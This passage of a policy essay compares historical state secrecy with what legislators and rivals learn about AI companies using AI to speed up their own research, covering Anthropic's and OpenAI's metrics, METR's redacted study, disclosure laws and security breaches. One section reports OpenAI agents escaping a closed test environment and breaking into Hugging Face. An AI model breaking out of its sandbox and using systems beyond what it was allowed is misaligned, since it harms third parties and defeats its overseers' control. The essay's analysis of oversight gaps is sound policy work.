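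Carson (2018), in *Secret Wars*, gives a reason for secrecy that Gibbs left out. Officials may hide something from the public because the public, if it knew, would force them to act against the adversary.

His most striking example comes from the Korean War, in which the Soviet Union was officially neutral. According to John Schuessler's review of the book in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people, who flew fighters or worked anti-aircraft defences in every major air battle from late 1950 until the spring of 1953. By the Soviet count, they shot down 1,097 aircraft.

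American intelligence soon noticed that Soviet pilots were fighting American ones, but neither the American nor the Soviet public knew. The Soviet side of the story emerged in the early 1990s, through interviews with former pilots and newly opened archives. According to Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*, declassified American documents then revealed that officials in Washington had known about the Soviet pilots and had actively helped to hide their involvement.

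Carson argues that both governments kept quiet because neither wanted the war to spread. If Americans had learned that Soviet airmen were killing their pilots, some would have demanded attacks on the Soviet Union, and Truman would have found it hard to refuse. A government that intervened secretly also signalled that it wanted to keep the war limited, and an adversary that noticed but said nothing signalled the same. Carson told E-International Relations that he traces the practice to the First World War, when leaders learned how miscalculation and public pressure could turn a regional war into a much larger one. He calls the practice collusion, though, as Lawfare points out, he mostly means tacit cooperation.

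In case studies of Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, his theory correctly accounted for 12 of 16 interventions. That is a good result for a theory about secrets, although he both designed the theory and judged the fit. *Secret Wars*, the Hudson Institute's review of the book, quotes his warning that the theory is not a "master cause" of all secrecy in war. Leaders may also be hiding an operation from people who would oppose it, or seeking a military advantage.

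Neither the satellites nor the U-2 took part in a shooting war, so applying Carson's theory to them stretches it. It still describes the satellites very well, since the officials who advised against disclosure in 1966 reasoned in much the same way. Khrushchev's silence about some U-2 flights fits the theory less well, since he was hiding his own weakness at least as much as preventing a crisis.

Cambodia is the hardest case for his theory. Hanoi and Washington both kept quiet, as it predicts, but Nixon feared people who wanted a smaller war rather than a public that wanted a bigger one. Schuessler asked how the same democracy could produce both kinds of secrecy, and suggested that the public might be too reluctant to fight in peacetime and too belligerent once a war has begun. Cambodia doesn't fit that explanation, because by 1969 the United States had been at war for years and much of the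 public wanted to leave.

Gibbs and Carson both predict silence after the adversary has found out, so silence alone can't show which is right. Whom officials told in private is more useful evidence. A closed committee briefing would not have forced Khrushchev or Hanoi to respond, so officials worried only about escalation had no obvious reason to withhold information from the committee, beyond the ordinary risk of a leak. The government secretly briefed the legislators responsible for ratifying the 1972 arms agreements, but it told five selected members of Congress about Cambodia and sent the Senate committee a false answer.

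Secrecy meant to prevent a wider war should lose its purpose when the war ends, or at least within a few years. The Korean armistice came in 1953, but the story of the Soviet pilots took about four decades to emerge. Carson's account can explain why Truman's officials said nothing during the fighting. The rest of the delay needs another explanation, such as a wish to protect intelligence sources, or habit.

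Officials may also keep programs secret because they are concerned about third countries. *The Sound of Silence*, a dissertation on negotiations over American bases abroad, argues that leaders deciding whether to acknowledge such talks often worry more about third countries than about people at home. Washington made a similar argument about Prince Sihanouk, but it maintained the secrecy over Cambodia after he fell from power.

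### Secrecy as routine

In *Secrecy*, Moynihan treated secrecy as a form of regulation that prescribes what citizens may know, whereas ordinary regulations prescribe what they may do. Governments publish ordinary regulations so that people can obey or challenge them. With secrecy, Moynihan wrote in the foreword to his commission's report, the citizen "does not even know that he or she is being regulated."

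Moynihan took from the German sociologist Max Weber the idea that bureaucracies routinely keep secrets. American officials had wide discretion to do so. Successive Presidents told them to protect "national security" without clearly defining it. When Moynihan wrote, about 5,300 people in the government could classify information on their own authority. Another two million officials, and a million people in private industry, could classify documents by following a guide or citing papers that were already secret.

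A secret can outlive its purpose without anyone deciding that it should, because officials may get into trouble for releasing a document but almost never for keeping it secret. Moynihan's account is therefore strongest on the late stages of a secret. It explains why Venona stayed classified for 15 years after the work stopped, and why the government would not acknowledge the name of its satellite office for almost 19 years after a newspaper printed it.

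Moynihan thought that the habit also distorted what officials believed. In the spring of 1960 the social scientist Lloyd Free organised a survey of 1,000 Cubans and found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. He published the results. American agencies received them, and the Cuban Embassy ordered ten copies. A year later the CIA landed Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, hoping to set off an uprising, but none came. Moynihan suspected that officials would have paid more attention to the survey if someone had stamped it secret. This is a guess about what officials were thinking, but it describes an asymmetry that arose without secrecy, because the rival read a published survey more carefully.

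Routine doesn't explain the secrecy over Cambodia, because somebody had to design the false reporting system.

### How deep each secret was

Pozen's theory of deep secrecy is about which secrets are worst, and his main test is whether outsiders can tell that anything is missing. It doesn't compete with the other theories, because he wasn't trying to explain why officials keep secrets. Two parts of his argument help sort these cases.

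The first concerns who gets told. Pozen argues that a secret becomes shallower as more types of people learn of it, not only as more people do. His example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader. A few Justice Department lawyers who hear about it add very little to the number who know, but they may object that it is illegal and take their objection to others. By this standard, the briefings in Congress opened the American secrets less than one would expect from the number of members told. The seven, the four and the five were nearly all party leaders or senior members of committees that dealt with military affairs or money, and Richard Russell was on two of the three lists. As far as anyone knows, none of these men brought in a lawyer or a sceptic.

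Pozen also predicts that a program will be a deeper secret if it is illegal, or if officials actively mislead people about it. The false records about Cambodia support this. The satellites were a much shallower secret, because voters knew that the government was refusing to discuss something, and most of those who cared could work out what it was.

Shallow secrets can still be harmful. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon drew attention to those that conceal illegal or possibly illegal conduct. William Beecher's newspaper story made the bombing of Cambodia a shallower secret, but the raids continued for another year.

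### Programs that stayed hidden

All of these theories are based on secrets that eventually came out. Unlike the six American programs, some others stayed hidden from the people they were meant to fool.

During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read a large share of Germany's enciphered radio messages and called the results Ultra. Thousands of people worked on it, but Germany never realised how thoroughly the British had broken its ciphers, and the British public did not learn of it until 1974. The Soviet Union, an ally that later became an adversary, received decoded messages during the war from John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park for part of it. He was also the probable source of the first Soviet report on the atomic bomb.

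In the summer of 1974 the CIA tried to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific floor, using a ship that was supposedly built to mine minerals from the seabed. Soviet vessels watched the ship at work for days and did not work out what it was doing. The ship recovered part of the submarine. The *Los Angeles Times* printed an incomplete account in February 1975, other reporters filled in the details in March, and the CIA then gave up its plan to go back for the rest. In this case the Soviet government seems to have learned what the ship was for from the American press, so the CIA had good reason to ask editors to hold the story.

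In the 1970s the Soviet Union also built up a large biological weapons program without Western governments or its own citizens knowing how large it was. It did so inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. Western governments had suspicions, but they did not grasp its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of the program's scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

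Large secret programs can stay hidden from a determined rival for years, sometimes with thousands of people involved, but this doesn't show how often they do. According to a summary in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, Carson found that other major powers "almost always" detect covert interventions. But an intervention that nobody ever detected would be hard to include in his study, and Dan Reiter warned in Goddard's roundtable that the record is probably thinnest for small interventions and for those by authoritarian governments.

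Carson's rate also covers only covert military action, which is hard to hide from a rival whose pilots or soldiers are being attacked. Codebreaking happens indoors, and an adversary usually needs a spy to learn of it. Only Moscow had a spy at Bletchley Park, and this explains better than any British security measure why Moscow knew of the codebreaking there and Berlin did not.

### Accidental and chosen asymmetry

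These cases involve two kinds of secrecy. In accidental asymmetry, the operators try to hide a program from the adversary and don't know that spies have discovered it, so overseers end up knowing less than the adversary without anyone intending it. In chosen asymmetry, the operators know that the adversary has found out, but they keep the program secret because of how people at home would react.

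The asymmetry was accidental for most of what Moscow knew about the bomb's design, Fuchs's reports from Harwell, the early years of Venona, and the first years after Pelton sold the secret of the cable tap. In Cambodia it was deliberate from the first night of bombing, since Nixon's officials assumed the North Vietnamese would notice the bombers overhead.

The reason for keeping a program secret can change once an adversary discovers it. Until the Soviet protest of 10 July 1956, Eisenhower had hoped that Soviet radar would miss most of the U-2 flights. He still had secrets to keep from Moscow afterward, such as the plane's range and the quality of its cameras. But his silence about the flights was now partly a choice, as his remark to Allen Dulles about the confidence of Americans shows.

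Some secrecy falls into neither group. In the 1960s American officials kept quiet about the satellites so that Soviet leaders would go on tolerating them. After about 1950 the officials guarding Venona had good reason to think that Moscow knew of it. In *Secrecy*, Moynihan quoted Benson and Warner's judgement that officials almost certainly thought any advantage in codebreaking too valuable to give up, even one "already known to Moscow." In both cases officials chose to stay silent, but not because of the public. In the last years before Venona was disclosed, though, they seem to have kept it secret out of habit.

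It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a program stayed secret out of habit or by choice, because an official who would rather not explain an old program can simply leave the file alone. Eisenhower's remark is valuable because people in his position seldom say such things in front of someone taking notes. Without such a record, the best evidence is what the operators did, such as whom they briefed and whether they kept the secret after their stated reason for it had gone. On both points, the evidence counts against the stated reason for secrecy about Cambodia and mostly supports the one given for the satellites in the 1960s.

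The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Operators who don't know about a spy can't report him to a committee, so a duty to report the adversary's discoveries would not have informed Congress in 1944. Telling a few independent people about the program from the start would have helped more, whatever Moscow knew. It is easier to write a rule against chosen asymmetry. If the law in 1956 had required the President to brief a committee whenever a foreign government detected a secret operation, the Soviet note would have triggered that duty on 10 July. The same rule would probably have failed in 1969, because Hanoi sent no note and the Air Force's own records placed the raids in South Vietnam.

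## What overseers and the public are told about AI speeding up AI research

The companies that build the most capable AI systems now use those systems to help build the next ones. The resulting speedup in AI research and development is called AI research acceleration. It comes from internal deployment, a company's use of a model in its own work before or without public release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors could do enormous good but might also raise the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Legislators therefore have reason to ask how much AI is already speeding up this research.

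Private companies run this AI research. The 1980 law that requires American intelligence agencies to keep two congressional committees informed doesn't cover these companies, and most of what outsiders know about the pace of their research comes from them.

### Measures the companies publish

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted on 17 September 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind the figure. The research group Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level,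 it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of Anthropic's research work had reached AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

Epoch's scale came from outside Anthropic, but the company applied it to its internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders can't repeat the ratings without those records.

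The share of work AI does also doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI instantly finished 26 days of work on a 100-day project and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would take 74 days, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people have to check what it does.

On 6 September, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by that month. It meant a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, for 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday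 of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI noted that they had more computing power. It expected overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. OpenAI claimed only that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", without saying by how much.

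### Anthropic's two versions of one estimate

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Readers of the public version could not tell that the judgment was this close.

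The difference came out because Anthropic had shown the private version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

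The public statement was probably an honest summary of Anthropic's best guess, but it didn't say that the company might already have passed the threshold, which is what an overseer most needed to know.

In May, METR (2026) had concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the sample and the questions were too weak to show much about overall risk, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the claims under review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

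### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published a much fuller study on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

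METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was a combined score from many tests, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI publishes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

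The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. When METR varied its method, its results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR thought the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

METR's figure and Anthropic's also measure different things. Anthropic estimated how much faster its research goes with AI than it would without it. METR compared recent progress with past progress, whatever the cause. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. On these numbers,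 Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" could have been right even in October, but the estimates are far too uncertain for anyone to be confident of that.

Some people at METR draw a stronger conclusion from the evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

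The most dramatic figure came from Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model, who thought on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. It is also the weakest figure, because it came from interviews and informal Slack polls, and METR itself had warned in May that people answer such questions badly. Even if accurate, it would apply only to each person's own tasks, and the company's models were evidently not improving 12 times as fast.

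METR also described three unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The first finished training in July, so some of the acceleration was happening in systems that nobody outside could test. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi also quotes, argued that the speed-up is clear only when these internal models are counted. A legislative aide who tracked every released model could have concluded that nothing unusual was happening.

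### What Anthropic kept back

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the extent of the redactions, and it included a table showing which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

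This made the evidence a shallow secret in Pozen's sense, because readers knew that something was missing and roughly what it concerned. They had the first two of the four levels of knowledge, since they knew that the acceleration exists and what it is for. They also had an uncertain estimate of how far it has progressed. They did not learn how it works, meaning which uses of AI are producing the gains.

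Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, worsening the risks METR was worried about. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to its safety policy.

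His argument is a good one against publishing research methods. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and other experts can't offer a different interpretation without seeing it. His argument alone also gives no reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator who would keep it confidential.

McCandlish also described the study as separate from the evaluators Anthropic has promised to embed in the company permanently. When Anthropic released its September index, it wrote that companies should "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Anthropic has done more to narrow that gap than the law required. But it decided what METR could publish about the reasons for METR's conclusions, and a company that cared less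 about the gap could have refused to let METR in.

### What companies have to report

OpenAI argued in its September post that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Existing laws require something different. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how four sets of rules treated internal deployment as of January 2026. Two of them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were signed in 2025 and are nearly identical on the subject. The third is the European Union's AI Act, whose Code of Practice explains how developers of the most capable models can comply. The fourth, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is only a bill in Congress.

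| Rules | Who receives reports | What they receive about internal use | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Confidential summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk; incident reports | Every quarter; within 15 days of an incident, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The same, and a registration statement from each large developer | Every quarter; within 72 hours of an incident, or 24 in the same emergencies; registration every two years |
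| EU AI Act and Code | European regulators | A high-level description of safety processes; reports of serious incidents | Incident reports throughout a model's life; detailed model reports only once the model goes on the market |
| Federal bill | The Department of Energy | Code, training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | On request, with yearly updates to Congress |

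New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so only California of the two states required companies to file such summaries during 2026.

California's Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services may pass these reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but legislators have no guarantee of seeing them. New York's office may also share them with other government bodies. The public gets the companies' general safety frameworks, and a transparency report before a company releases a new model to others. A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it doesn't release.

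These duties are about catastrophic risk. None that Kwon and Casper describe requires a company to state how much AI has sped up its research, so a company that considered the speedup safe could presumably file an honest summary without giving a figure for it.

The two state laws also leave much to the companies' judgement. A developer must review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. That matters for research tools, because a few engineers may try one out and half the company may depend on it six months later, with no launch date in between. The developer also sets its own criteria for when a change to a model requires new disclosures. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then trains and connects it a little further every day in February. The company can treat each change as too small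 to report, even though the system may be much more capable by March.

The European rules look broader on paper. Kwon and Casper think that the Act would usually cover a company using a model internally in Europe, and that its scientific research exemption would not cover using AI to speed up commercial model development. But nobody has tested those boundaries. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly see the general description of safety processes, but not the detailed reports on what the model can do.

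The biggest weakness is verification, because regulators in both states get summaries without the underlying test data and cannot check them independently. The federal bill would give officials the data itself, but they would first have to know which company to ask and what it was running. Users, reviewers and journalists notice what a model can do when it is on sale, but not when it is used only inside the company. Incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. California protects employees who report concerns, but only those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

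### The unpublished federal framework

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before their release. On 4 August the White House discussed the resulting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework and that the administration did not plan to publish it. A person familiar with the meeting told her that only a handful of companies attended.

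The terms are therefore known only from people who heard them. Developers can reportedly give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, though Nolan's source said nobody had clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, and the tests may be classified.

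Secrecy about the tests is easier to defend than secrecy about the rules, because a developer or foreign government that knew the exact tests could prepare for them. Publishing the review's length or the kinds of company it covers seems unlikely to help either of them do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules, complained that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work.

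The framework would reveal little about research acceleration even if officials published it. Companies were reportedly told to hand over models as close to launch as possible, by which time their own researchers may have been using them for months. If a company never meant to release a model, no launch would trigger a review. One reported term would limit the developer's employees' access to the model during the review. That could slow research for up to 30 days, but the government still would not learn how much the model had sped up research before then.

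On 4 August, the day the companies met at the White House, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its unclear standards for judging a model's national security risk (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026; Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Gillibrand sits on both the Intelligence and the Armed Services Committees. The senators complained that in June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models over a security concern that it didn't disclose at the time. They asked for an answer within 30 days. MeriTalk reported that week that the administration had still not said publicly what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

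A committee may still have had a closed briefing, but a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee would have had less reason to put such questions in a public letter if she already had the answers. The companies whose models the framework covers had at least heard its terms.

### Senator Banks's questions

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, asked more directly about models that companies keep to themselves. He wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 5 August 2026, and his office released the letter the next day as *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). He used a phrase from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group, which had warned of an "undisclosed models loophole", meaning that the best models are those that companies have just finished training and only their staff know about.

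Banks asked which information about such models mattered most for national security and public safety, how well companies protected them from theft, and how a new oversight body might deal with them. He also asked when companies expected AI to become capable of "substantially accelerating AI research and development". Within about ten days, Anthropic partly answered that question in a public risk report, which Banks would have learned about from the news, as the public did. The report stated that AI had already made Anthropic's research significantly faster.

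Banks asked for a staff briefing within 60 days, which would have been by 4 October. It was his second such request that year. The first, in a letter dated 14 May, asked for a staff briefing within 60 days on the policy questions raised by Anthropic's Mythos model (Banks, 2026). The second letter covered new events, so it doesn't show that the first went unanswered. But a letter from one senator can't compel a Cabinet member to reply, and neither letter required anything of the companies.

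### A disclosure lag at OpenAI

The incident that prompted Banks's August letter also shows how long a company can take to tell the public about its internal decisions. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At least one of the models involved was unreleased. Banks noted that OpenAI did not realise its system was responsible until several days after Hugging Face detected the intrusion.

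On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

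| Decision or event inside OpenAI | When | When the public heard | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-week pause in training models intended for release | From 20 July at the earliest | 18 August | At most 29 days |
| Evidence that the model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | 7 August | 7 August | None |
| A shift of computing power from Astra to other models | The week after 7 August | 6 September | About three weeks |

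OpenAI's account suggests that the pause happened between 20 July and 6 August, which would mean it was already over when OpenAI announced it. When Banks wrote to Bessent about unreleased models on 5 August, he did not know that OpenAI, the main subject of his letter, had stopped training some of them.

A month is short compared with the delays over the atomic bomb or Venona, and OpenAI had good reason to secure its systems before discussing them. In the second row's case, it told the public on the same day that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it released the following month. OpenAI chose the timing in both cases. California's 15-day deadline could have applied to the break-in if it counted as a critical safety incident, but Kwon and Casper describe no duty to report a pause.

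The third row shows a shift in computing power that the earlier announcements would not have revealed. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra on 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59 percent. Researchers found other uses for the machines, and allocation to OpenAI's other models rose by 17 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. Total computing barely changed in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Someone who knew only about the restrictions could easily have thought that OpenAI's research had slowed much more than it had.

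## What rival states can learn about AI work inside American companies

A foreign intelligence service can read everything that AI companies publish about the pace of their research on the same day as American legislators. It can also try to get what they don't publish by breaking into company systems or recruiting employees. Most of the public evidence concerns China, and much of it is about Chinese companies. What those companies learn may or may not reach the Chinese government.

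### Speed, methods and weights

The companies have announced that they use AI to speed up their research, so any rival already knows about the speedup and its purpose. Its size and the methods behind it are less public, though the size can be a single number that an employee could mention in casual conversation.

An "algorithmic secret", such as a new research idea or a training technique, may be only a few sentences long, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). A thief could copy it from an internal document or a messaging platform. Toner runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

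A rival state that stole the weights of a model good at AI research from an American company could use the model for its own research the same week, but it still might not know how the company had trained the model or how much faster the company's research was going. Toner estimated that the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes it harder to copy unnoticed.

| Route | Size of the speedup | Methods | Model weights |
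|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into messages and documents | Yes, if employees discuss it | Many of them | No |
| Breaking into the systems that hold the models | Perhaps | Some, from the code | Yes |
| An insider | Yes | Those the insider works with | Only with the right access |
| Hiring a former employee | Up to the day the person left | What the person remembers | No |
| Distillation through a public product | No | Hardly any | No, though it passes on some abilities |
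| Open publication | What companies choose to announce | Some | Only if the developer releases them |

### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

The closest known parallel to the historical cases is from early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The hacker copied details about the design of the company's technology from employees' discussions in an online forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The New York Times first reported the breach more than a year later, citing two anonymous sources. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted the article as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

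OpenAI's executives told employees about the break-in at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They thought the hacker was a private person and knew of nothing linking him to another state, so they saw no danger to national security. The company did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

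The public record doesn't show when the government found out. Officials could have read about it in the Times on 4 July 2024, about 15 months after the staff meeting, and some may have heard earlier.

Whether this was a case of asymmetric ignorance depends partly on whether the hacker worked for a rival state. The executives may well have been right that the hacker was a private individual, but they reached that conclusion without asking the FBI, which is better placed than a software company to recognise a foreign intelligence service. A private hacker could also sell a rival state what he took.

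An intruder could learn about methods from the forum, but in 2023 could have learned little about how much AI was speeding up AI research, because AI was doing little of that research. A similar break-in now could reveal much more. An intruder who could read the Slack messages behind Anthropic's own figures could independently estimate the speedup, perhaps with evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's published study.

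OpenAI may have had another security incident. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there on preventing harm from future AI systems, said in a podcast interview that the company suffered a major security incident a few weeks after he circulated a memo criticising its security, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. The Times linked his remarks to the 2023 break-in, but OpenAI replied that it had dealt with that break-in and told the board before he joined. If he and OpenAI both had their dates right, he was describing a different incident, about which the public knows almost nothing.

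### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Over about a year from May 2022, he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. A few months after he began copying them, Rongshu, a young Chinese company, offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and circulated a document saying that it had experience with Google's computing platform and just needed "to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, he had an intern use his Google ID card to make it look as if he was at the office.

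Prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, describes the thefts as committed for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. Judge Vince Chhabria threw them out on 20 August because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended to help the Chinese government or known that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent program, but only in late 2023, after he had copied the files. The judge upheld the trade secret convictions and on 1 September sentenced him to just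 under a year in prison.

In the August ruling, Chhabria called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing he called them a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but neither implies that Beijing was involved.

It is also unclear whether anyone in China learned anything from the files. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. Some of the stolen material concerned chip designs, which Toner pointed out are of little use to a thief without access to an advanced chip factory, most of which belong to one Taiwanese company. The case is good evidence that one employee could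 copy detailed methods for months, but it reveals little about what a rival government knows.

### Hiring and publication

Toner told the senators that algorithmic secrets often move between companies, and between countries, in the memories of people who change jobs. These people would also know roughly how much AI had sped up research at their old company, but that knowledge would soon be out of date. Someone who left Anthropic in February 2026, for example, would have missed the steep rise in Claude's share of the research over the next six months.

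It is hard for AI companies to prevent leaks by restricting whom they hire. The Times noted that federal and California law forbid OpenAI from rejecting applicants because of their nationality, and that by some measures China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers. Toner wanted companies to have more freedom to vet and monitor the few people with access to the most sensitive secrets, but she opposed broad measures against immigrants because American AI companies depend on them. It is not known how much former employees have already taught foreign competitors, since conversations with new colleagues don't appear in server records.

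Foreign governments and legislatures get access to published research at the same time, but a foreign government may still learn more from it. If it can consult people who train large models, they will see which technical details matter, while a legislator's aide may not. They may also notice when American researchers stop publishing on a subject, as Flerov did with fission in 1942.

### Distillation through public products

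A developer distils a model by sending it many requests and training a weaker model on the answers. For example, a company whose model is poor at programming could ask Claude to solve 100,000 programming problems, throw out the answers that don't work, and train its own model on the rest. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American developers forbid competitors to do it, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

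In 2026 American companies and then the US government made a series of accusations against Chinese developers. Some give figures in exchanges (a request and its answer), and one gives a figure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI | DeepSeek and others | No total given |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
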